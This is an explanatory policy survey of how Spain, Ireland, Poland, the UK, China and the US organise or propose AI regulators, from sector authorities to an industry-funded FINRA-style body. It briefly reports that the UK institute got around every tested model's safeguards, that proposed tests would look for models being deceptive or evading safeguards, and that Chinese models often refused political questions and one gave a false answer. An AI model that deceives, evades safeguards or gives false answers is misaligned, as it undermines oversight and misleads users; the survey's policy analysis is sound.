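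Spain's government chose to divide AI supervision among several bodies rather than give it all to the specialist agency it had just built. Its bill, which parliament published in June 2026 as Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), explains that AI systems are so varied that their supervisors need expertise in each field. EU law also encourages this division, because it gives financial supervisors a role in their own sector and requires special independence from whoever oversees AI in policing, border control and the courts.

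Under the bill, AESIA would supervise AI used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and most essential services, and check that companies tell people when they are dealing with a machine. The data protection agency and its regional counterparts would supervise AI used in border control and most biometric identification, and the governing council of the judiciary would oversee its use by courts and the police. The Bank of Spain would supervise most credit scoring and the securities regulator the rest. The insurance directorate would supervise AI used to price life and health insurance.

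Under the bill, AESIA also takes over AI supervision from any product regulator that reports it lacks the people, money or technology, until that regulator reports that it can do the work itself. AESIA receives complaints from the public on behalf of all the authorities and publishes the penalties they impose. An authority whose decision could affect another authority's field must first ask that authority for an opinion, which is due within ten working days.

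AESIA's weak point is its power to punish. Three years after its creation, the agency was still waiting for parliament to let it impose fines. According to the bill, only a statute can define offences and give an authority the power to penalise them, and AESIA was created by decree. An August 2026 dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house, lists the bill as assigned to the economic affairs committee. If it passes, a company that fails to report a serious incident will commit an offence in the most serious class, and AESIA will have six months to adopt a new legal form suited to its duties.

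In the meantime the agency has mostly tested systems and taught people about the rules. Its director, Alberto Gago, said in Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026) that it had tested 12 high-risk systems in fields such as health, employment and critical infrastructure. He also said that questions from companies and the public had risen from between 500 and 700 in the first year to at least 1,200 in the first half of 2026. The tests took place in a sandbox, and AESIA used them to produce 16 practical guides, according to Europa Press' *AESIA reafirma su compromiso para que la IA en empresas sea motor*. This is useful preparation, and more than most EU countries had done by then. But companies choose to join a sandbox, so the tests show little about how a staff of 30 would fare against a company that resisted.

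### Ireland: a coordinator without a sector

Ireland began with its existing regulators, and by September 2025 it had designated 15 authorities, including the central bank, the Data Protection Commission, the railway regulator and the Marine Survey Office. According to Law Society Gazette's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025), the government also planned to set up a National AI Office by 2 August 2026. The office would coordinate the authorities, deal with Brussels, run a sandbox and give the others access to technical experts. A railway regulator may need an AI specialist only a few times a year, too rarely to justify employing one.

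An outline of the law followed in February 2026. The Law Society Gazette's *AI Office will be statutory independent body* (2026) reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, welcomed the plan to make the office independent by statute. The outline would also have designated the office a market surveillance authority, though with no sector of its own to supervise.

The bill of 17 June did not designate Ireland's AI Office as a market surveillance authority. EU law requires a country's single point of contact to be one, so Mondaq's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) concludes that Ireland would not comply without the designation. The omission also leaves the office unable to investigate or punish companies. The article describes the office's influence over the other authorities as "coordinative, advisory, and reputational".

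Parliament passed the bill without amendment, and the president signed it on 21 July. On 30 July the minister for enterprise announced that the office had been established and named Paul Byrne, a former executive of the Irish Medical Council, as its first chief executive, according to Mondaq's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026). The act came into force the next day. On 5 August The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported that the government had also filled the top posts on the board. The AI Office of Ireland was therefore in place days before its deadline. The government intended to restore the missing designation by ministerial order, which would cure the legal defect but still not give the office a sector to supervise.

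The office is a separate legal entity with a board of seven. The minister appoints the board on the recommendation of the state's recruitment service, and the board appoints the chief executive. The office supports joint investigations, advises the minister and promotes the use and public understanding of AI. It also keeps a public register, which brings together information that no sector regulator would otherwise have in full. According to Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework* (2026), the entries include serious incidents involving high-risk systems and every case of a prohibited practice in Ireland.

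The sector authorities have the coercive powers. Their officers can inspect premises unannounced, take a product apart to see how it works, and ban a system they reasonably suspect of endangering people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The February outline also let them demand source code for high-risk systems as a last resort. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, pointed out it was unclear whether this covered a model's parameters, which can matter more than the code.

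This arrangement depends heavily on goodwill. The AI Office can offer the Marine Survey Office an expert, but none of its listed functions lets it order that authority to open a case.

### Poland: the agency that shrank

Poland went furthest towards a single body by making its Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI in Polish) the country's only market surveillance authority. Lithuania also chose a single authority but gave the job to its telecoms regulator.

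The Polish digital ministry's plan of September 2025 called for a commission to take decisions and a separate bureau, with its own legal personality, to do the daily work. The ministry argued that Poland had too few AI specialists to spread among many regulators, which would end up bidding against one another for them. It also argued that one well-funded body would be cheaper than a dozen small teams.

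The finance ministry objected that EU law did not require a new budget unit, and suggested putting the work inside the digital ministry. Later it proposed giving the work to the telecoms regulator. In November the digital ministry submitted two versions of the bill, one with the independent bureau and one in which its own staff would serve the commission. The government chose the second. Króliński's brief gives the figures for both stages.

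| | Plan of September 2025 | Draft of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the daily work | A separate bureau | A unit in the digital ministry |
| Source of money | The central state budget | The digital ministry's budget |
| Cost over ten years | 448 million zlotys (about €105 million) | 278 million zlotys (about €65 million) |
| Staff planned by 2027 | 100 | 70 |

The commission lost more independence in the last weeks of drafting. The January bill gave the commission's chair sole authority over personnel in the ministry's unit. The February version gave that authority to the ministry's director general, who need only "cooperate" with the chair. The commission can decide cases freely, but the ministry manages and pays the staff who investigate them.

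The February draft still guaranteed the independence of the chair, the members and the ministry staff who act for them. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, so the minister can't appoint the chair alone. The other members include representatives of the competition, telecoms, financial and broadcasting regulators.

Poland's president signed the act on 24 July 2026, and most of it took effect on 11 August. According to Spider's Web's *Polska powołuje "policję od AI". Nadchodzą kontrole i gigantyczne kary* (2026), the Sejm then found that its rules had no procedure for electing the commission's chair and had to amend them. In September it elected Pamela Krzypkowska by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, and the choice went to the Senate for consent, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). The commission was due to hold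 its first meeting in November.

Krzypkowska knows the field from running the digital ministry's research and innovation department, where she was responsible for Poland's national language model and for building two AI computing centres. This also means the regulator's first head comes from the ministry that promotes Polish AI and employs the regulator's staff. Campaign groups asked about the commission's independence at her Senate hearing, described in Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). She presented the commission mainly as a body that would help companies apply the law, and made sandboxes a priority. But she also said the first inspections would target systems that assess workers' emotions, which EU law bans, and apps that produce fake nude pictures of real people.

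The commission can inspect companies, impose fines and take illegal systems off the market, according to TVN24's *Rząd szykuje kontrolę nad AI w Polsce. Komisja przyjęła projekt ustawy*, published while the bill was in the Sejm. The bill allowed the commission to withdraw a system within seven days if the system threatened life, health or fundamental rights. The act's rules also cover general-purpose models unless it provides otherwise, but this has little practical effect because the European Commission supervises those models.

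The Polish bill goes beyond EU law by letting a company ask for a binding opinion on how the rules apply to its product. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska tworzy urząd do nadzoru nad AI* explains that if the commission misses the deadline, its silence counts as agreement with the company. That makes the cut from 100 staff to 70 more serious than it looks, because an overloaded office that missed deadlines would approve by default interpretations of the law that nobody there had read.

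### The United Kingdom: a bill without a regulator, and an institute without powers

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It was a private member's bill, which is a bill introduced by a legislator who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law without the government's help.

The bill would have required the government to create an AI Authority. Most of the Authority's functions would have resembled those of the Irish office: keeping existing regulators consistent, looking for gaps between their responsibilities, and reviewing whether laws on product safety, privacy and consumer protection were adequate for AI. It would also have monitored risks across the economy and accredited independent AI auditors. Developers would have had direct obligations to the Authority, which they do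 not have to the Irish office. Anyone training an AI system would have had to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property used, and let accredited auditors examine their systems. The bill left offences and fines to later regulations, so much of its force would have depended on the ministers who wrote them.

The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it lapsed the same month when Parliament closed for a general election. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, but it did not get past its formal first reading that year.

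The Labour government that won the election had promised a narrower approach that was tougher on large models, with binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful ones. It published no such bill in 2024 or 2025. Ministers first delayed it and then spoke of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Moving AI strategy to the Cabinet Office in 2026 was a step towards coordination, but sector regulators remained in charge of enforcement, and none of them oversees how frontier developers train and test their models.

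The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examines those models. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. When the government renamed it, it focused the institute more closely on crime and national security and dropped bias and free speech from its remit. In 2025 the institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and also had access to publicly funded supercomputers. That budget was more than ten times what Poland set aside each year for an authority with the power to fine.

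The institute gets access to models by agreement with their developers, who decide what to show it and when. Several leading developers promised early access at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and a year later the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

By the end of 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and found ways around the safeguards of every system it tried to break. It gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, so that companies and other governments can use the same methods, and it funds outside research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its findings go directly to ministers, so a developer that wants good relations with the British government has a reason to listen, though developers face no penalty for ignoring them. Testing also carries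 risks. In July 2026 one of the institute's tests affected a real outside project.

### Cost, expertise and coordination

The Polish finance ministry saved about €4 million a year over ten years. It objected to the expense of a new institution, not to its independence, but the bureau lost its independence along with its budget. Even the reduced plan gives Poland more than twice the staff that AESIA had in 2025. It is unknown whether the plan costs more than the Irish model. Króliński notes that countries which rely on existing regulators expect them to absorb the work, so the expense is spread across many budgets and nobody adds it up. A finance ministry comparing one known figure with fifteen unknown ones will tend to think the new body is more expensive.

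The digital ministry's argument about scarce specialists is strong for a country that can't match private salaries. The best evidence against it is a World Bank study of Norway, cited by Króliński. When Norway merged its financial supervisors, it assigned the same examiners to banks and insurers, and lost more in specialised knowledge than it gained in consistency. Poland has tried to avoid this by giving four regulators seats on the commission, but none of them deals with medicine, schools or policing, where AI can do some of its worst damage. Spain and Ireland leave decisions with people who know the sector and let them borrow technical help, which seems better for products such as medical devices. This works only if the central body has enough experts to lend, and 30 people is not many for seven authorities.

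The British institute's success in recruiting suggests that money helps more than legal form in attracting staff. Smaller bodies can share what they know, as AESIA did in September 2026 when it hosted officials from Poland and Lithuania in an EU-funded project on applying the AI Act, according to Europa Press' *La Aesia recibe en A Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania*.

The clearest advantage of a single body is coordination. Suppose a company sells a tool that screens job applicants and also identifies them by their faces. In Spain, AESIA would handle the hiring part and the data protection agency could have authority over the rest, with ten working days for each opinion. In Poland, one commission would take the whole case, and one official would represent the country on the European AI Board. Ireland, with one of the most dispersed systems in the EU, found it needed a new office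 to coordinate the others, and Holmes proposed a similar body for Britain.

It will take longer to learn how these arrangements perform against a company that resists enforcement. The special duties for most high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and until then the three EU countries will mainly enforce bans and labelling rules.

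## Calls for a national AI agency in China

At the end of 2026 China had no dedicated AI regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, leads a group of ministries that each oversee part of AI. Chinese scholars have called for a single agency since 2023, and one group based its argument almost entirely on what other governments were planning.

### The argument from foreign plans

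Wang, Chen and Xiong, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published a survey of AI regulation in the EU, the United States and Britain in August 2024. They found that the EU regulates an AI product before, during and after its sale, while the other two mostly step in after something has gone wrong. Their first recommendation is that China set up a specialised body to write AI rules and coordinate enforcement.

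The proposal argues that skill in regulating AI gives a country more say over international rules, that the United States, Britain and the EU have proposed regulators of their own for this reason, and that China should have one too. It also raises the concern that rivals would settle on standards that held back Chinese technology. The agency would stay in regular contact with selected companies and prepare them for foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act.

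The argument depends on what the foreign bodies were, so the table describes the main ones in the survey as they stood when the survey appeared.

| Body | Status in August 2024 | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group on AI (52 members) | Founded in 2018 | None |
| EU task force on ChatGPT | Existed | None of its own |
| European AI Office | Founded in February 2024 | None until August 2026 |
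| US National AI Initiative Office | Founded in 2021 | None |
| US National AI Commission | A bill that did not pass | None proposed |
| US regulator announced in 2023 | Existed, as a testing institute | None |
| Britain's data protection, competition and financial regulators | Existed | Yes, under general laws |
| British AI Authority | A bill that had lapsed in May | Some proposed |
| Global AI authority in London | An idea | None |

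At that point, only sector regulators could compel companies in Britain, which relied on them instead of a single agency. The survey attributes the AI Authority bill to Britain, but it was Lord Holmes's private member's bill. The survey's best example is the European AI Office, which it describes only as a 2023 proposal, although the Commission had already founded it. Neither the United States nor Britain has since created an AI regulator.

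The argument about influence abroad does not depend on these precedents. A government that wants to shape technical standards needs people who understand the technology and have the authority to negotiate, but a testing institute can supply such people, as the American and British ones do.

Other Chinese scholars used much the same foreign evidence but made different recommendations. *Comparison of artificial intelligence governance models* (Shen, Gong and Gong, 2025) contrasts the EU's binding law with American self-regulation. It recommends that the Chinese government name one lead body and form a group to coordinate the ministries, which would meet every quarter and share information on a common platform. It does not call for a new agency. *人工智能立法* (Xu and Zhang, 2024), on what China can learn from the EU's AI Act, lists the lack of a clear regulator among five faults in Chinese AI legislation.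 It recommends that central and local authorities work together and share the task with others outside government.

### The scholars' model law

The most detailed proposal for an agency comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where a team led by Zhou Hui, a scholar of internet law, published a model AI law in August 2023. The draft is a reference for legislators and has no legal force. DigiChina published an English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

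Article 12 makes a "National AI Office" the governing body for "AI development and management". The office would write rules, organise standards and audits, run a warning system for AI risks, take complaints and investigate breaches. It could summon a company, make it hire an outside auditor and order it to suspend its work. For serious breaches it could impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. Because the office would also be responsible for developing AI, it would face the same conflict of aims that critics see in the European AI Office.

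#### How the permit list would work

The office would keep a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a permit. For anything not on the list, companies would only have to file a notice with the authorities.

An applicant for a permit would have to be a company established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would need specialists in safety and human supervision, an emergency plan and a report assessing the AI's security. The office would check within ten working days that the file was complete, then decide within 45 days, which it could extend by ten. The permit would state how long it lasted and what it covered. If a technical improvement changed the risks, the company would have to apply again.

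Large models would not automatically need a permit. Article 43 sets separate duties for developers of "foundation models", a term the draft does not define but which roughly corresponds to large models. Each developer would need a risk management system and an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. Developers would also have to publish a social responsibility report every year and stop serving customers who seriously broke the law. The article contains no compute threshold.

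The effect on large models would therefore depend on the list, which the office would have to publish at least six months before the law took effect. If the list included the most capable models, developers would need the office's approval before starting a training run, because the draft requires a permit before "research and development" and defines that term to include training and optimising models. Approval could take 55 days from the acceptance of an application, whereas the EU requires only a notice.

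If the office left large models off the list, their providers would have to file within ten working days after launching a service. Current rules require them to file before launch, so the draft would appear to relax the procedure. But the draft also requires companies to carry out safety evaluations under existing national regulations, which might keep the earlier deadline in force.

In DigiChina's forum *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, published in the same month as the draft, several contributors saw the list as the main uncertainty. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which produced the translation, called the draft "hazy" on which abilities count as high-risk. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology. Both points are fair, and they matter most for large models, because a single entry on the list would replace a light filing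 rule with a licence requirement for training.

Another contributor, Qiheng Chen, objected that the draft treated open-source models like any others, though their makers may be unable to afford continuing compliance. The team's second version, of April 2024, reduced or waived liability for open-source AI provided free and openly, as IAPP's *Navigating AI's uncharted waters* explains. This is an important concession in China, where leading developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. The third version, Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (June 2025), keeps the permit list and adds protection for whistleblowers.

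Scholars led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law wrote a rival to the model law, which is available in English in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. The rival draft deals at length with who is liable for misuse and would allow developers to train on copyrighted material in most cases. A team at Zhejiang University published another draft in October 2026.

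Such drafts only sometimes influence legislation. In 2005 another team of scholars drafted a privacy law at the request of a government office. The project stalled for years, and the privacy law China passed in 2021 kept little of the draft.

### Filing a generative AI service

China's current system is based on the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in China.

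The company first has to check that it obtained its training data lawfully and that the model will not produce prohibited content. The rules require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban, among other things, content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the nation's image. If the model produces such content, the company must filter it out and retrain the model.

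The company must then complete a security assessment if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes general chatbots. It sends the assessment and its other documents to the Cyberspace Administration. The law firm Haldanes describes two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the generative model.

Officials then review the documents and examine the service itself. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, cite a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised teams that audited models, concentrating on how often they answered politically sensitive questions appropriately. The company can open its chatbot to the public only after it completes the filing. Pan and Xu treat this procedure as government approval, which makes it close to a licence to launch.

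After launch, the company must handle complaints and correct unlawful output. Since September 2025, it has also had to label what the chatbot generates, with one label that users can see and another hidden in the file so platforms can recognise AI content when somebody reposts it.

By 30 June 2026 companies had filed 988 generative AI services, according to official figures in Gerundino, Mao and colleagues (2026), *Solutions for frontier AI safety*. They filed 238 in 2024. Companies had also registered 598 applications and functions through a lighter procedure for products built on a model that has already been filed. Most of these services are ordinary products, so the total is not a count of frontier models.

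The Cyberspace Administration also runs enforcement campaigns. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive material. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes another campaign in April 2026, which dealt with unfiled services, weak security reviews and missing labels. In June the administration opened a platform where the public can report violations.

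### Controlling content and controlling dangerous abilities

This system was built on China's censorship of the internet, and it affects how the models answer. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model also gave a false answer, describing Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

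The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so poor technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. But it also came from a university, and the paper states that its results do not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

A model that answers political questions as the authorities wish may still help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank. Unlike the EU's code for frontier developers, the Chinese filing rules do not centre on tests for such abilities. They apply when a service is about to open to the public, but a dangerous model can do harm before that, inside the company that trained it.

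Ethics review comes somewhat closer. Under rules in force since March 2026, an organisation working on AI must have an internal ethics committee review its work. Outside experts may also have to review some high-risk projects, including highly autonomous AI for settings where safety is critical. The rules cover research as well as products, but a company's own ethics committee is a weak check on it. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, also covers safety but is voluntary.

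China does not appear to require developers to report training runs. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that the public cannot use, and The Legal 500's account of the country's AI rules lists no reporting requirement based on compute. If the Hangzhou company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and used it only in its own laboratory, it would not have to file under the generative AI rules.

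Gerundino and colleagues describe a shift in Chinese AI policy in 2026 from controlling content to controlling what AI does, prompted by the spread of agents such as OpenClaw, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. At a briefing in November, an official promised safety standards covering AI models from development to operation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report of the briefing, presents them as among the fullest guidelines yet for preventing loss of control over AI. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If the standards become binding, this requirement would be China's nearest equivalent to incident reporting in Europe and California.

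### The national AI law in late 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, said in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, and in March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on the legislation. By early November the government had not published a draft.

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports the latest promise, made on 3 November by Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency. Wang said the government would speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, alongside laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin reports no commitment to a new agency. The government also plans transition periods for companies and sandboxes for particular industries, which suggests that existing ministries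 will do much of the work.

In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University defend passing rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law once conditions are ready. They would give the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment the force of higher-level law. Zhi works at the same academy as the model law's lead author, so opinion on timing differs even within that academy.

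In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court also issued 24 provisions on applying existing laws to AI disputes, according to Qazinform's *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes*. Someone harmed by an AI system must generally show that the company was at fault, and judges will consider what the company did to prevent the harm.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

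Foreign testing institutes can talk to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its founders call it China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to describe what the association does.

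They found a network of existing institutions that represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. The network uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

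When the study appeared in June 2025, the association did not test models itself. Some of its members did, and they checked, for example, whether a model would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear. The association also had no power over companies. Its leaders said it had the government's support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish the exact relationship. They expected its influence to come mainly through well-connected members, and thought the government's main motive was probably to gain a place in international talks.

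### One agency or the existing ministries

Supporters of a single agency first point to overlapping responsibilities. Suppose an app offers medical advice in the cloned voice of a real doctor and uses the conversation to sell a company's supplements. The Cyberspace Administration is responsible for the service's filing and labels, the health authorities for AI in medicine, the market regulator for misleading sales, and the police for fraud. Chinese writers call this "nine dragons governing water", after a myth in which several dragons share control of it. A National AI Office could handle the whole case. It would also give foreign governments one office to contact about a dangerous model, whereas the safety association can attend meetings but can't commit any ministry to act.

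Overlap between ministries is an inconvenience they can reduce by agreeing on who leads. The gap in oversight before a model launches is harder for them to close, because no ministry is clearly responsible for finding out what an unreleased model can do. If a laboratory discovered that its new model could carry out a cyberattack on its own, the filing rules would not require it to tell anyone while the model stayed inside the company. I think this would be the best reason for an agency, but the survey by Wang, Chen and Xiong barely covers it.

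The main argument against a new agency is that the Cyberspace Administration already does much of what one would do. It can keep a service off the market, audit it and order changes, and it has dealt with hundreds of companies. A new agency would need years to develop the same procedures. The government could instead add tests for dangerous abilities to the security assessment and require it earlier, before a company uses a powerful model internally. The administration's auditors are best known for checking political answers, so they would need help from people who understand biology and hacking, some of which could come from members of the safety association.

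Sector ministries also learn from small trials. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces how local pilots in self-driving cars and financial AI grew into national standards. Pilots suit products that a city or a bank can test on a limited scale, but they suit frontier models less well, because a model whose parameters are public is available everywhere at once.

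Rivalry among ministries is a reason to want a single agency, but it is also the most likely reason one would fail, since each ministry would have to give up some of its authority. Scholars also called for a new data protection agency, but the 2021 privacy law left the Cyberspace Administration to coordinate existing regulators. Shi observes that enforcement remains split among the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and sector regulators. Shi concludes that a National AI Office would need explicit powers to investigate and enforce, and that the law would have to limit what existing bodies can do. The model law gives the office those powers, but Article 12 calls only for the ministries to "closely cooperate".

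## A US body funded by industry, on the model of financial self-regulation

In the summer of 2026, American officials and AI executives discussed a self-regulatory organisation, a regulator that AI companies would pay for and a federal agency would supervise. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates the firms that trade shares and bonds for the public. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, described the idea as a middle option between leaving the market alone and direct controls such as nationalisation or a moratorium.

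### How FINRA works

American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, a private non-profit organisation. Firms have to apply for membership and pay FINRA's fees, and their salespeople have to pass its exams. FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records. FINRA also monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It can fine, suspend or expel a firm that misleads its customers.

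The firms that FINRA supervises pay for it, but they cannot stop paying and stay in business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. A firm that loses its appeal can go to a federal court. On FINRA's board, governors who represent the public outnumber those from the industry.

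In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found in a preliminary 2024 ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sees a dilemma in the ruling, because loose government supervision lets a private regulator use public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

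The same dilemma would be worse for an AI body that could keep a model off the market. A federal agency's review of the body's refusal could outlast the model's short commercial life, but the refusal would achieve little if the company could sell the model during the review. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional. In the abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he argues that existing government systems are badly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the safeguards.

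### The Hassabis framework

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the most influential version of the idea, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. It proposes an American standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire world-class specialists and pay for large-scale testing.

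The body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update regularly. European and Californian law instead use compute thresholds. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do more directly than compute does, but the body would not know whether a model was covered until the company had trained at least an early version of it. Models below the benchmark thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

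At first, companies would voluntarily submit their frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields. It would also look for signs that a model was deceptive or trying to get around its safeguards. Hassabis wants developers to keep a model's written reasoning readable by humans, so that testers can follow how it reached a decision.

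Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The framework does not specify who would decide whether the tests met that standard. This second stage would in effect be a licensing system. FINRA's compulsory membership rests on an act of Congress, and the AI body would probably need one too.

Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. He wanted it to start work "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

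Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Amodei's agency could block a model's release from the day the agency opened, whereas Hassabis's body could only advise until its voluntary stage ended. But Hassabis's plan would let testers find out whether their tests worked before anyone's product depended on the results.

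### The Treasury plan and its opponents

Three days after Hassabis published his framework, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under the plan, an independent regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. According to Eastland and Cook, the plan was partly a response to complaints from AI companies about improvised federal action, including the June export controls on Anthropic's models. It was also meant to reassure Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking. Both industries would have helped set the safety standards.

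The officials had not settled how to pay for the regulator, what it would test or what the SEC would do. The SEC's expertise is in company disclosures and financial fraud, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public. The SEC can supervise FINRA competently because it regulates brokers itself, but it would have had to learn about biological weapons and software exploits before it could judge an AI evaluator's work.

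Hassabis's proposals won praise in July from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of SpaceX. The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprint of a mid-September Wall Street Journal article, attributes the idea's failure to objections from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each told Trump that he worried about who would sit on the body and that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up.

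Meta and SpaceX compete with those three developers, and Nvidia sells chips to all of them, so the objectors had their own interests. But others in the industry besides Trump's friends shared the worry. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them.

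Bessent used similar language before the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September. "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture," he said, arguing that it would stop innovation, and he called for more open-source models. He also said that the administration had spent six months on a framework for AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. His warning did not necessarily mean that he had given up on an industry-funded body, since a supporter of one could also fear capture, but it showed how open the plan was to that charge.

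At the same hearing, Bessent said AI companies were asking to be exempt from legal liability, and he opposed any such exemption. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* notes that Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between companies, which is much less than immunity for the harm a model causes. OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for such harm.

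OpenAI said on the day of the hearing that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report on 28 September that the three companies had a name for the body and had modelled it on FINRA. FINRA's authority, though, comes from federal supervision and compulsory membership, and a body without them would lack that authority.

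The next day's White House accord did not create a common body. Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed the FINRA model among current proposals on 2 December. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. He plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### Companies that pay for their own tests

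Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, consider the choice of institution the easy part. They identify five problems any such body would have to solve, beginning with independence. They compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

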